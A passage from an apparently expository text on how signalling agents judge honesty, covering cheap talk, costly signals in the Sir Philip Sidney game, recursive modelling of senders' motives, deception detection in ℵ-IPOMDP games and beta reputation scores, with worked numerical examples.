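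A milder version of this happened in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, although their receiver has a good reason to discount. A learning sender must sometimes try messages at random. Suppose it does so a tenth of the time and otherwise reports the number it sees. After "0.9", the receiver's best action is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, because the message may be random. A sender that sees 0.9 then does better to send "0.95", which leads to an action of 0.905. A sender that sees 0.95 does better to send "1", and one that sees 1 has no higher message to send, so these two states end up sharing a message. The simulated senders experimented far less, but near 0 and 1 they too ended up using the same message for groups of neighbouring states.

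### Cheap talk from a biased sender

Partners often want nearly, but not exactly, the same thing. Suppose the food lies somewhere on a path of length 1, at a distance *s* from the fork, with every point equally likely. The receiver chooses a point *a* at which to stop and search. It wants to stop at the food, so its loss is (*a* − *s*)². The sender would like it to stop slightly further on, where it would also guard the sender's nest, so the sender's loss is (*a* − *s* − *b*)², where *b* is the sender's bias. The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that sending one does not itself change either partner's loss or commit anyone to an action, and the receiver cannot verify what it says.

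If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add *b* to each one. If the receiver then subtracted *b*, the sender would add 2*b*, and so on, so exact reports cannot be an equilibrium. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender's reports in equilibrium are vague. It divides the path into intervals and reveals only which interval the food is in. The intervals follow in four steps, which Wolitzky sets out for this case:

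1. Given two stopping points to choose between, the sender prefers the one closer to *s* + *b*. It therefore induces the nearer stop when *s* is below some cut-off and the further stop when *s* is above it, so each message covers one unbroken interval.
2. A receiver that knows only the interval does best to stop at its midpoint.
3. At the cut-off *t*ₙ between two neighbouring intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so *t*ₙ + *b* lies halfway between them. This gives *t*ₙ₊₁ − *t*ₙ = (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁) + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one before.
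4. If the first interval has length *w*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

If *b* = 1/20, three intervals are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 ÷ 20 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four are not because 2 × 4 × 3 ÷ 20 = 1.2, which is above 1. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.133, and the cuts fall at 0.133 and 0.467. The receiver stops at 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. When the food is at 0.467, the sender wants the receiver to stop at 0.517. That point is 0.217 from both 0.3 and 0.733, so the sender is indifferent between them, as step 3 requires.

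An equilibrium with two intervals exists only if 4*b* < 1, so the sender conveys nothing when *b* ≥ 1/4. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column shows how much communication reduces the receiver's average loss.

| Sender's bias *b* | Intervals | Reduction in the receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 27% |
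| 1/4 or more | 1 | none |

A small bias therefore does little harm if the receiver knows about it and allows for it. In equilibrium the sender is honest, because the food is in the interval it indicates. Its messages are also more precise about nearby food, because the shortest interval covers the nearest distances. A sender that wants its companion to go further is more believable when it says that the food is close. The receiver will be misled if it takes an exact figure literally, because the sender has a reason to exaggerate the distance.

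The sender also loses from this vagueness. With these payoffs its average loss is the receiver's average loss plus *b*², so both agents prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including babbling, and theorists have looked for reasons to expect the best one. Wolitzky describes a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), which rules out any equilibrium in which a sender that sees food at 0 would gain by proving it. For *b* = 1/20, this sender wants a stop at 0.05. With two intervals the receiver stops at 0.2, so the sender would gain by proving the truth and getting a stop at 0. With three intervals it gets a stop at 0.067, which it prefers to 0, so only the equilibrium with three intervals passes the test.

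A sender with a small bias can still be fully honest if the states are far enough apart. In one of Wolitzky's examples the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender that sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the resulting action is only 1/16 from the one it wants. With a bias below 1/8, the same claim would lead to an action further from the one it wants than an honest report would, so the sender tells the truth. The states in the foragers' original choice between two paths are also far apart, so a slight difference in tastes need not make either of them lie.

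When the conflict is so strong that one agent's gain is the other's loss, free messages convey nothing useful. Yet a sender that always wants the same outcome can still be informative about something else. Wolitzky's example, from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, is a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale of either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

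Training may not lead to any of these equilibria. Garrido-Merchán argues that an informative protocol that isn't an equilibrium will not survive training. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations with a biased sender, no particular code was stable, but communication stayed informative. The sender used one message for all states above a threshold, and below it kept shifting towards messages that meant slightly higher states. At any moment, the messages below the threshold came close to revealing the state, and both agents did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model. The receiver benefited because it always knew the current code. A receiver that relied on an old code would overestimate states below the threshold.

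### Signals that are costly to send

A signal that burdens its sender can be credible because of that burden. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the *handicap principle*, that when interests conflict, signals must burden the sender to be honest. A peacock's long tail makes it harder to escape from predators, so only a fit male can survive with one. Grafen (1990) formalised the idea in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* and proved that it can support stable signalling under fairly general conditions.

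Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game (1991) is the standard model of signalling between relatives. He named it after a wounded English soldier who gave his water to a comrade in greater need. *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals* (Catteeuw and Manderick) uses a version in which the sender is either needy or healthy, and only the sender knows which. The sender can signal or stay silent, and the receiver can give its water or keep it.

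A receiver that keeps the water is sure to survive, and one that gives it away survives with probability *S*. A sender that gets the water is sure to survive. Without it, a healthy sender survives with probability *V* and a needy one dies. Signalling multiplies the sender's chance of survival by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the fraction of that chance lost by signalling. Each agent's payoff is its own chance of survival plus a fraction *r* of the other's, where *r* measures how closely they are related.

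Honest signalling means that the sender signals only when needy and the receiver gives only after a signal. Take *S* = *V* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5. Each agent then makes the following comparisons:

- A needy sender gets 1.4 − *c* by signalling and 0.5 by staying silent, so it signals if *c* is below 0.9.
- A healthy sender gets 1.3 by staying silent and 1.4 − *c* by signalling, so it stays silent if *c* is above 0.1.
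- A receiver that sees a signal gets 1.3 − 0.5*c* by giving and 1 by keeping, so it gives if *c* is below 0.6.
- A receiver that sees no signal gets 1.4 by keeping and 1.3 by giving, so it keeps the water.

Honest signalling is therefore stable for costs between 0.1 and 0.6. The cost is the same for needy and healthy senders, but needy senders gain much more from the water. If the signal had no cost, it would not be honest here, because every healthy sender would use it too.

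In these comparisons, only the healthy sender needs the cost as a reason to be honest. A needy sender would signal truthfully without it, so a penalty that fell only on liars would work as well. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders for which lying itself is costly. This case falls between cheap talk and models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A designer could also pay senders for truthful reports.

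Bergstrom and Lachmann point out in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* that the cost of honest signalling can exceed its benefit. To be believable, a signal must cost at least as much as a healthy sender would gain by bluffing, however rare healthy senders are. But the signal's benefit depends on how common they are. If the receiver would otherwise give its water to everyone, the signal only saves it from giving water to healthy senders. The table compares the average payoffs from honest signalling at a cost of 0.1 with those when the sender never signals and the receiver always gives.

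| Share of senders in need | Arrangement | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | honest signalling | 1.30 | 1.325 |
| 50% | always give | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 80% | honest signalling | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| 80% | always give | 1.40 | 1.30 |

When 80% of senders are needy, both agents would do better without signals, although honest signalling is still stable. Bergstrom and Lachmann find the same problem in a version by Johnstone and Grafen, in which each agent's condition can take any value between 0 and 1 and signals can have any strength. In this version, both agents do better if the receiver guesses, unless their relatedness is above about 0.816. For full siblings, whose relatedness is 0.5, guessing raises the receiver's payoff from 1.260 to 1.281 and the sender's from 1.083 to 1.109.

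Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, argue that signalling can also burden receivers, because assessing a sender thoroughly takes energy and time and can be risky. When the extra information is worth little, receivers do better to settle for signals that are easier or safer to assess but less reliable.

### Learners in the Sir Philip Sidney game

Stability means that honest signalling would last once established, but agents that start without it may never get there. Catteeuw and Manderick tested this with 100 learning agents that met in random pairs. The agents used Q-learning, as Calvano and colleagues' sender did. Each agent kept a running estimate of the payoff from each action in each situation. It chose at random 1% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. In each game the sender was equally likely to be needy or healthy.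 Each agent played about 10,000 games as sender and 10,000 as receiver. Catteeuw and Manderick averaged 100 simulations for each combination of cost and relatedness, with *S* = *V* = 0.8.

For these payoffs, honest signalling is stable if *c* is above 0.2(1 − *r*) and *r*(1 − *c*) is above 0.2. On a chart of cost against relatedness, these conditions mark out a region that narrows to a tip at *c* = 0.153 and *r* = 0.236. The agents learned honest signalling only near that tip. In much of the rest of the region, more than 90% of games ended with a silent sender and a receiver that gave its water anyway. Catteeuw and Manderick explain this by comparing equilibria, finding that honest signalling never emerged where another equilibrium made at least one agent better off and neither worse off.

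They also found partly honest signalling where full honesty is unstable. With *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.25, signalling harms healthy senders too little to deter them. Needy senders almost always signalled, and healthy ones did so about half the time. Receivers gave the water about 90% of the time when they saw a signal and kept it otherwise. About a third of the signals were therefore bluffs, and a signal raised the probability of need only from 1/2 to 2/3.

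The payoffs do not quite support Catteeuw and Manderick's interpretation of this mixture as an equilibrium. With a third of signals false, a receiver gets 1.025 on average by giving and 1.06 by keeping. Giving is better only if fewer than about 16% of healthy senders bluff. The receivers were too trusting, perhaps because their estimates depended heavily on the last few games.

Bluffing did not always increase with conflict. At a signal cost of 0.05, it was most common at a relatedness of about 0.3 and became rarer as relatedness fell towards 0.2, where receivers stopped giving water. Below that point, senders also stopped signalling. About half the games still counted as honest, but only because a healthy sender stayed silent and the receiver kept its water, which it would have done anyway.

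Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, go further and claim that the game gives no incentive for honest signalling. For each setting, they ran 1,000 simulations in which two Q-learners played 500 rounds, acting at random in the first 50. The sender could stay silent, send a weak signal at a cost of 0.25 or a strong one at 0.75. They predicted that the sender would learn to stay silent, and that the receiver would learn always to give or always to keep, depending on the payoffs. The table shows how often each agent learned the predicted behaviour under the learning settings that worked best.

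| *r* | *V* | *S* | Prediction for the receiver | Sender learned silence | Receiver learned as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | always keep | 83.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | always give | 46.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | always give | 82.4% | 48.2% |

The predicted behaviour was the most common in every case, though sometimes it appeared in less than half of the runs. In the last setting, the receiver's estimates for giving and keeping differed by only 0.139, compared with 0.410 in the second setting, and in 38.5% of runs the receiver learned to alternate between giving and keeping.

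These results are weak evidence about honesty, because the sender was either needy in every round of a run or healthy in every round. There was no change to signal, and a receiver could learn whether giving was worthwhile without one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue that signalling never benefits the sender, but they compare the sender's payoffs from signalling and silence while holding the receiver's action fixed, and a needy sender signals in order to change that action. Their simulations do show that relatives whose needs never change often learn to manage without signals.

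## Judging a message by the sender's reasons for sending it

A receiver that knows what the sender stands to gain can consider whether the sender would have sent the same message if it were false. If lying would have gained the sender nothing, the receiver has a reason to believe the message. But the sender can foresee this reasoning and choose its messages accordingly, and the receiver can foresee that too. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others *theory of mind*. Modellers who use it to assess honesty must specify how many of these steps each agent takes and where the reasoning starts.

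### What a message is worth to its sender

The computer scientists Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee proposed such a model in *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (1993). In their Recursive Modelling Method, an agent combines its own payoffs with a model of the other agent. That model contains the other agent's payoffs and its model of the first agent, and so on. The agent solves the innermost model first and works outwards. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee define the value of a message as

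value = sender's expected utility after sending − sender's expected utility before sending

When sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, the message has value to the sender only if it changes what the sender expects the receiver to do. A receiver that knows the sender's payoffs can calculate what the message would be worth to a sender that knew it was false, and doubts the message if that value is positive. The sender then recalculates the message's value in light of that doubt, and the two agents can continue like this to any depth.

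A receiver can have reason to believe a message even if neither agent assumes that the other is honest. Suppose a wall hides a goal from the receiver, and the sender announces that the goal is there. The message is worth 2 to the sender if the goal is there and the receiver believes the message, and 0 if there is no goal. The sender would gain nothing by lying, so the receiver believes the announcement. The sender can predict this, so it announces the goal when there is one.

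The sender could also invent a goal and claim that it is worth 15. This lie gains the sender 5 whether or not the receiver believes it. The receiver can work out that the sender would make the claim even if the goal did not exist, so the claim is no evidence that it does. However, the sender still has a reason to lie. Sending a message does not itself change the sender's payoff, so the gain of 5 means that even a receiver who disbelieves the claim must act differently after hearing it.

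If the phantom goal is supposedly worth only 4, the method gives no answer. The sender gains from lying only if the receiver believes the message, so a receiver that notices this should disbelieve it. But a sender that expects disbelief would not lie, so a receiver that takes this into account should believe the message after all. Belief and disbelief keep alternating with each further level of reasoning.

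In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no message is worth sending. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The sender might promise to cooperate, but even a receiver that believed the promise would defect. The receiver's estimate of the sender's honesty therefore makes no difference to what either agent does.

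The alternating case has a solution if the agents may choose at random. Suppose there is food behind a rock one time in three, and only the sender can see whether it is there. The receiver gains 1 by going to the rock if it finds food and loses 1 if it doesn't. The sender gains 2 whenever a call brings the receiver to the rock, but loses 1 whenever it calls falsely, because it has to leave its own food to make the lie convincing. The sender therefore gains by lying if the receiver believes every call, and loses if the receiver believes none. But if a sender that sees no food lies half the time, and the receiver follows half the calls it hears, neither can do better by changing alone. A call then raises the probability of food from 1/3 to 1/2.

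To reach this equilibrium by reasoning, each agent would have to know the other's strategy, know that the other knows this, and so on without limit. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, cites an argument by Halpern and Moses that agents cannot achieve such common knowledge in practice. His later models stop the reasoning at a finite depth.

### Sincerity in the belief update

The standard model of a lone agent that faces a hidden state is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In 2005 Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended it to the *interactive POMDP*, in which an agent also has beliefs about other agents. If *S* is the set of states of the world and Θₖ is the set of possible models of the sender at level *k*, the receiver's beliefs cover

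- *S* at level 0;
- *S* × Θ₀ at level 1;
- *S* × Θ₀ × Θ₁ at level 2, and so on.

Each model contains the sender's beliefs and *frame*, which includes the sender's possible actions, what it can observe and its rewards. A model is always at least one level shallower than the agent that uses it, so the chain of models ends with an agent that models nobody.

Gmytrasiewicz's *communicative* interactive POMDP adds messages. In his example, a friend called Joe checks the weather in Palo Alto and announces that it is 45 °F outside, when the listener expected about 60. In simplified form, the listener updates its beliefs by the rule

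P(*s*, *θ*′ | *m*) ∝ P(*m* | *θ*′) × Σₒ P(*θ*′ | *o*, *θ*) P(*o* | *s*, *θ*) × P(*s*, *θ*)

Here *s* is the temperature, *o* is the reading Joe saw and *m* is what he said. The listener's model of Joe is *θ* before he looked and *θ*′ afterwards. The term P(*o* | *s*, *θ*) describes his accuracy, which is poor if his weather app is set to Chicago. The term P(*θ*′ | *o*, *θ*) describes how the reading changed his beliefs. The term P(*m* | *θ*′) reflects his sincerity, as the probability that he would say *m* given the beliefs in *θ*′. It is low for a truthful Joe who believes it is 60 degrees, but may be high for a prankster with the same belief.

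The full rule also includes what the listener and Joe each did, what the listener observed and what it said to Joe. If Joe says it is 45 degrees while putting on shorts, the listener has to find a model of him that makes both the message and the action likely. Both are likely if he is playing a prank or tolerates cold unusually well, but not if he is sincere and dislikes the cold.

To calculate the sincerity term, the listener assumes that Joe chooses messages for their expected utility. Gmytrasiewicz gives two versions of this assumption. Under the hard criterion, a sender chooses only among its best combinations of message and action, with equal probability for each. Under the soft criterion, better combinations are more likely, but the sender sometimes chooses others. If *U* is the sender's expected utility, then

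P(*m*, *a* | *θ*) = exp[*λU*(*m*, *a*)] ÷ Σ exp[*λU*(*m*′, *a*′)]

where the sum covers every combination available to the sender. The parameter *λ* measures how reliably the sender picks its best option. At *λ* = 0 the choice is random, and as *λ* grows the soft criterion approaches the hard one.

In the wall example, these criteria give a weaker answer than Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's method did. Suppose the hidden goal has a 50% chance of existing, and the sender can only announce it or stay silent, where silence has a payoff of 0. Under the hard criterion, a sender that sees a goal always announces it, while a sender that sees none is indifferent, so it announces a goal half the time. After an announcement, the receiver's belief in the goal is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The table compares this with a case in which a false announcement lowers the sender's payoff by 1.

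| Receiver's model of the sender | Belief in the goal if a lie gains nothing | Belief in the goal if a lie costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (*λ* = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft criterion, *λ* = 1 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Soft criterion, *λ* = 3 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Hard criterion | 0.67 | 1 |

A receiver can be certain that an announcement is true only if lying would leave the sender worse off, or if indifferent senders tell the truth. When the sender and receiver share a common payoff, lying usually does leave the sender worse off.

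### Two agents and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz works through a cooperative game in which the sender has no reason to lie. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. Each agent can open a door or listen, and a listening agent hears the tiger growl from the correct side 60% of the time. Each gets 20 if both open the door with the gold, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

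Suppose one agent has heard two growls from the left, which raises its belief that the tiger is there from 0.5 to 0.69. Its partner then reports a belief of 0.6. The first agent works out that a sincere partner would hold that belief only after hearing one growl from the left, so it counts the message as a third growl and raises its own belief to 0.77. Adopting the partner's figure, or averaging the two, would have lowered the first agent's belief, even though the report is evidence that the tiger is on the left.

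In the next round, the agent hears another growl from the left and its partner reports 0.77. That figure reflects three growls, but the agent already knows about two of them, including one that it reported itself. It therefore counts only one as new, and its belief rises to 0.88. If it had counted all three, it would have reached 0.94 too early. Counting each growl once, the agent reaches 0.94 at the fifth step and opens the right-hand door. Without messages, it would have to wait until the eighth step, even if every growl came from the left.

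Gmytrasiewicz only sketches what happens if the partner might be a rival. For a simple version, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the partner is a rival who reports the opposite of what it heard. After two growls from the left and a report of 0.6, the agent's belief rises from 0.69 to 0.74 instead of 0.77. Because the report agrees with what the agent heard, the probability that the partner is friendly also rises, but only from 0.80 to 0.82. A report that favoured the right would have lowered it to 0.77. The agent learns little about the partner from a single message because its evidence about the tiger is so weak.

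The reasoning has to begin with an agent that does not model other agents, and Gmytrasiewicz assumes that this agent takes messages literally. It mixes the message with its own belief, in a proportion it could learn from past rewards. In the tiger example, this literal listener adopts the belief it hears. A rival would have a reason to lie to this listener, and an agent that models the rival can infer this.

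These calculations soon require a lot of computation. If an agent considers *M* models of its partner at each level, *l* levels require it to solve about *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs, which is 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. For a finite number of steps the problem is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient general method, and for an unlimited number no algorithm can solve every case. Messages add more computation because the agent has to consider each message in combination with each action. If a message can state any probability, there are infinitely many possible messages.

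### When the sender reasons more deeply

A receiver can detect a lie if its model of the sender includes the reasoning behind the lie. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019), in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*, suggest that agents can protect themselves by reasoning to a greater depth than the sender and planning further ahead. But if both sides try to reason more deeply than the other, one may always fall short. A receiver can't fully model a deeper sender, because that sender already has a complete model of the receiver, so the receiver would have to represent itself from outside.

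Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, argue that the shallower agent can still notice when its partner's behaviour fits none of its models, even if it can't work out why. They simulate a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, the sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, the two split the unit as proposed. If it refuses, neither gets anything.

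The receiver assumes that it faces one of three simple senders. The first makes random offers, the second tries to keep more than 0.1 for itself, and the third tries to keep more than 0.5. If the receiver identifies either of the last two, it refuses low offers to raise the next ones. It can't influence a random sender, so it accepts any offer from one.

A deeper sender can exploit this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the other simple senders would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other run of the same length, so the receiver keeps believing the sender is random and keeps accepting. In the simulations, the deeper sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when it had the lower minimum, and 70% more when it had the higher one.

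The new receiver still updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but also runs two checks on each type of sender in its model:

1. It checks whether the offers are typical of that type. The receiver simulates 200 series of offers and compresses each with the file-compression program gzip. Repetitive offers compress unusually well, so the receiver rules the type out if the real series lies too far towards either end of the simulated range.
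2. It checks whether its own total reward is typical. It simulates the rewards that the type would have produced and rules the type out if the actual total is unusually low or high.

A type that fails either check stays ruled out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it abandons its model and refuses all further offers, so both agents lose the remaining rewards. The sender knows how the checks work and can predict when they will end the game, so it has a reason to exploit the receiver less.

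Two settings control how strict the checks are, one for the offers and one for the reward. Setting either to 0.1 accepts the middle 80% of the simulated range, and 0.3 accepts the middle 40%. Alon and colleagues tried five values of each setting, with 50 simulations for each combination. The deeper senders still pretended to be random, but had to vary their offers and make some higher ones. With 0.1 for the offers and 0.3 for the reward, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%.

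A smaller gap does not always benefit the receiver. Alon and colleagues compare the receiver's average reward with 0.1 a round, their figure for an exploited receiver. Against the deeper sender with the lower minimum, the receiver earned more than this under most settings and double under the best. Against the sender with the higher minimum, it earned more than 0.1 only when both settings were 0.1. Stricter settings ended the game early, which punished the sender without helping the receiver.

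The receiver also mistook random senders for deceivers. Even with both settings at 0.1, the probability of a false alarm approached one half by the end of the game, and under strict settings it came close to 1. The checks cause many of these false alarms because, at a setting of 0.1, a random sender's total falls outside the accepted range by chance in about one round in five, and a single failure permanently rules out the random type. With loose settings, the receiver's average reward from random senders was about 0.4 a round, compared with an expected 0.5.

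Whether the checks are worthwhile therefore depends on how common deceivers are. The checks gained the receiver at most about 0.1 a round against a deceiver and lost it at least about 0.1 against random senders. If both figures applied to the same settings, a receiver would benefit from the checks only if it met deceivers more often than random senders.

### Tricking the trickster

Alon and colleagues also test a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and in the cases described here only the row player knows which. The row player picks the top or bottom row, and the column player picks a column at the same time. The numbers in the tables are the row player's gains and the column player's losses.

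| | Table 1: left | Table 1: middle | Table 1: right | Table 2: left | Table 2: middle | Table 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player that expects the column player to choose at random picks the top row in table 1, where it averages 2 instead of 0.67. In table 2 it picks the bottom row. The column player can therefore infer the table from the row and choose a column where it loses nothing. A row player that reasons more deeply exploits this inference. In table 1 it first plays the bottom row, so the column player thinks table 2 is in use, chooses left and loses 4. This produced an average gap of 7 points between the two players.

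A column player that reasons even more deeply recognises when the row player is bluffing with the bottom row in table 1, so it chooses right and gains 2. The row player has no model of such an opponent, and without the new check it attributes the unexpected choices to chance. With the check, it notices that the choices are atypical and switches to the row with the best worst-case reward, which is the top row in table 1. The column player responds by choosing the middle column, and both get 0. The players learn their rewards only at the end, so the row player detects the problem from its opponent's choices alone.

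Neither game includes messages. Offers and moves can create a false impression of the sender, but they are not reports because they have no fixed content. A receiver could run similar checks on a series of reports if its models predicted which reports each type of sender would make. Alon and colleagues do not test this.

### If the model of the sender is wrong

A receiver that judges a message by its sender's reasons needs to know the sender's payoffs, and small errors can reverse its conclusion. In one of Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's examples, the sender has a clear reason to lie when the supposed value of a phantom goal is 15, but the question has no answer when the value is 4. In the tiger game, both agents know that they have the same payoffs. A receiver that is unsure can include several possible sets of payoffs in its model, but the accuracy of its conclusion then depends on the probabilities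 it gives them. In the wall example under the hard criterion, with a penalty for lying, the receiver's belief after an announcement drops from 1 to 0.83 if there is a one-in-five chance that the sender is a rival that announces a goal whether or not there is one.

The sender may also be less rational than the receiver assumes. In the same example, a receiver that applies the hard criterion is certain that the goal exists, but if the sender's choices follow the soft criterion with *λ* = 1, the correct probability is 0.77. Some senders don't weigh the consequences of their messages. The urn-based senders described earlier learned to mislead without any model of the receiver, so a receiver that looked for a plan behind their calls would find none. The checks proposed by Alon and colleagues don't require a plan, but they become less reliable as behaviour becomes more erratic, because almost any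 series of actions then looks typical.

Stopping at a fixed depth avoids endless alternation but can make the answer arbitrary. Gmytrasiewicz proves that his planning method always produces definite values when the depth is finite. Yet in a case like the phantom goal worth 4, a receiver that stops one level later would reach the opposite conclusion. The answer also depends on how the innermost receiver is assumed to behave. If it halves reports, as one forager did earlier, even a sender with the same payoff as the receiver has a reason to inflate them.

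When partners share a task, an agent that refuses to work with an honest partner loses the benefits of cooperation, and with equal payoffs the partner loses just as much. The checks can't distinguish a deceiver from a harmless partner that the receiver has modelled badly. Even a partner that gives more than expected can trigger them, unless the receiver looks only for low rewards. Alon and colleagues compare this oversensitivity to paranoia, and suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how well the behaviour fits each model. A receiver could then respond to a poor fit by checking a report for itself before it stops cooperating.

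Reasoning about motives is most useful when the receiver knows that lying would clearly leave the sender worse off. The receiver can then trust even a stranger's first message. But if it has misjudged what the sender wants, repeating the same reasoning won't reveal the mistake. To detect it, the receiver has to compare the sender's reports with what it later finds.

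## Judging a sender by its record

A forager that follows a call to the end of the path finds out whether the call was true. If it remembers who sent each call and whether it was true, it can estimate how reliable that sender's next call will be without modelling what the sender wants.

### Counting confirmed and refuted reports

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a standard way to do this for electronic commerce, where traders have to decide which strangers will keep to a contract. Suppose that each of a sender's reports is true with the same unknown probability *θ*, and that every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After *s* confirmed and *f* refuted reports, Bayes' rule gives each value a weight proportional to *θ*ˢ(1 − *θ*)ᶠ. Statisticians call this a beta distribution, and its mean is the receiver's estimate that the next report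 will be true:

estimate = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2)

The estimate for a sender with no record is 1/2. After eight confirmed reports and two refuted ones, it is 9/12, or 0.75. Two confirmed reports and no refuted ones also give 0.75, but one more refuted report would lower that estimate to 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the longer record. A receiver should therefore keep both counts as well as the estimate.

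The method assumes that *θ* never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. Real senders can lose sight of the food or develop new aims. A common remedy is for the receiver to multiply both old counts by a *forgetting factor*, a number below 1, before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, eight confirmed and two refuted reports give an estimate of 0.79 if the refuted ones came first and 0.66 if they came last.

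Forgetting also discards good evidence. With a factor of 0.9, the two counts can't add up to more than 10, so even an endless run of true reports can't raise the estimate above 11/12, or about 0.92. With a lower factor, the estimate adapts faster when the sender changes but relies on fewer reports. The best value depends on how often the sender changes, which the receiver usually doesn't know.

### Liars and poor observers

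The estimate measures only reliability. As with the foragers' calls earlier, a figure of 0.75 can't show whether the sender lies or sees badly, and a longer record only makes the figure more precise. The difference matters when conditions change, because a sender that sees badly would report more accurately if it had a better view, while a larger prize would give a dishonest sender more reason to lie.

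To tell lies from honest mistakes, the receiver can separately measure how well foragers see from the ridge, perhaps by climbing up to look for itself. If foragers up there nearly always see the correct side, a poor view doesn't explain an error rate of one in four, although this sender might still have bad eyes. The receiver could then test the sender on questions where it would gain nothing by lying.

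The receiver can also learn from whether the errors favour the sender. Suppose the sender can reach the food, and nine of its ten false calls sent the receiver away from a meal that the sender then ate. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or harm the sender, nine or more of the ten would help it only about 1% of the time. Glare on one path could lead an honest sender to make the same pattern of errors, so the receiver should check for such causes first. The receiver can also watch where the sender goes. A forager that calls "left" and then hurries to the right probably didn't believe its call.

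Keeping separate counts for different kinds of report makes these patterns easier to see. A sender that lies only by saying "left" has a worse record for "left" than for "right", and a pooled count would hide this. But each separate count contains fewer reports, so it takes longer to become reliable.

### Trust built up and then exploited

Suppose a sender makes 20 true reports about small meals, each worth 1 unit to the receiver. It then reports a large store of food across a river. If the receiver crosses, it will gain 20 if the report is true and lose 100 if it is false, so crossing is worthwhile only if the probability that the report is true is above 0.833. The sender's record gives an estimate of 21/22, or 0.955, for that probability. The receiver therefore crosses, but the report is a lie, and the receiver loses five times what it gained from all the earlier reports.

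The lie lowers the estimate only to 21/23, or 0.913. A receiver that relied on this figure would accept the same bet again, and the estimate would fall below 0.833 only after four such lies. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the sender is as likely to lie about the river as about small meals. The table shows what other ways of using the record would give when the lie arrives.

| How the receiver uses the record | Belief in the report | Expected gain from crossing |
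|---|---|---|
| Counts all reports equally | 0.955 | 14.5 |
| Applies a forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.907 | 8.9 |
| Allows a 10% chance that the sender lies only at high stakes | 0.900 | 8.0 |
| Counts only reports at high stakes, of which there are none | 0.500 | −40.0 |

Forgetting lowers the figure slightly, but it would do the same to an honest sender's. The underlying difficulty, shown in the third row, is that an honest sender and one saving its lie for a large prize both tell the truth about small meals. Twenty true reports are therefore equally likely from either, and the probability that the sender is an exploiter stays at 10% however many such reports arrive. Counting only high-stakes reports avoids the loss, but the receiver would also refuse every honest sender's first important report.

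The receiver therefore has to base its estimate of exploiters on other evidence, such as the sender's payoffs. It can also limit how much it risks on one report. The fear of a ruined record deters a sender only if it expects to need that record later, and one large gain may be worth more to it than many small ones.

### New names, unchecked reports and hearsay

A sender can escape a bad record by changing its name. With two confirmed and eight refuted reports, its estimate is 0.25, but under a new name it would be 0.5. The receiver can remove this gain by giving new senders a lower starting estimate. If it used (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *f* + 10), a newcomer would start at 0.1, and an honest one would need eight confirmed reports to reach 0.5. The receiver would then trust honest newcomers less because dishonest senders can pose as new ones. Marks without a known author are even harder to judge,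 because the receiver has no record to add them to.

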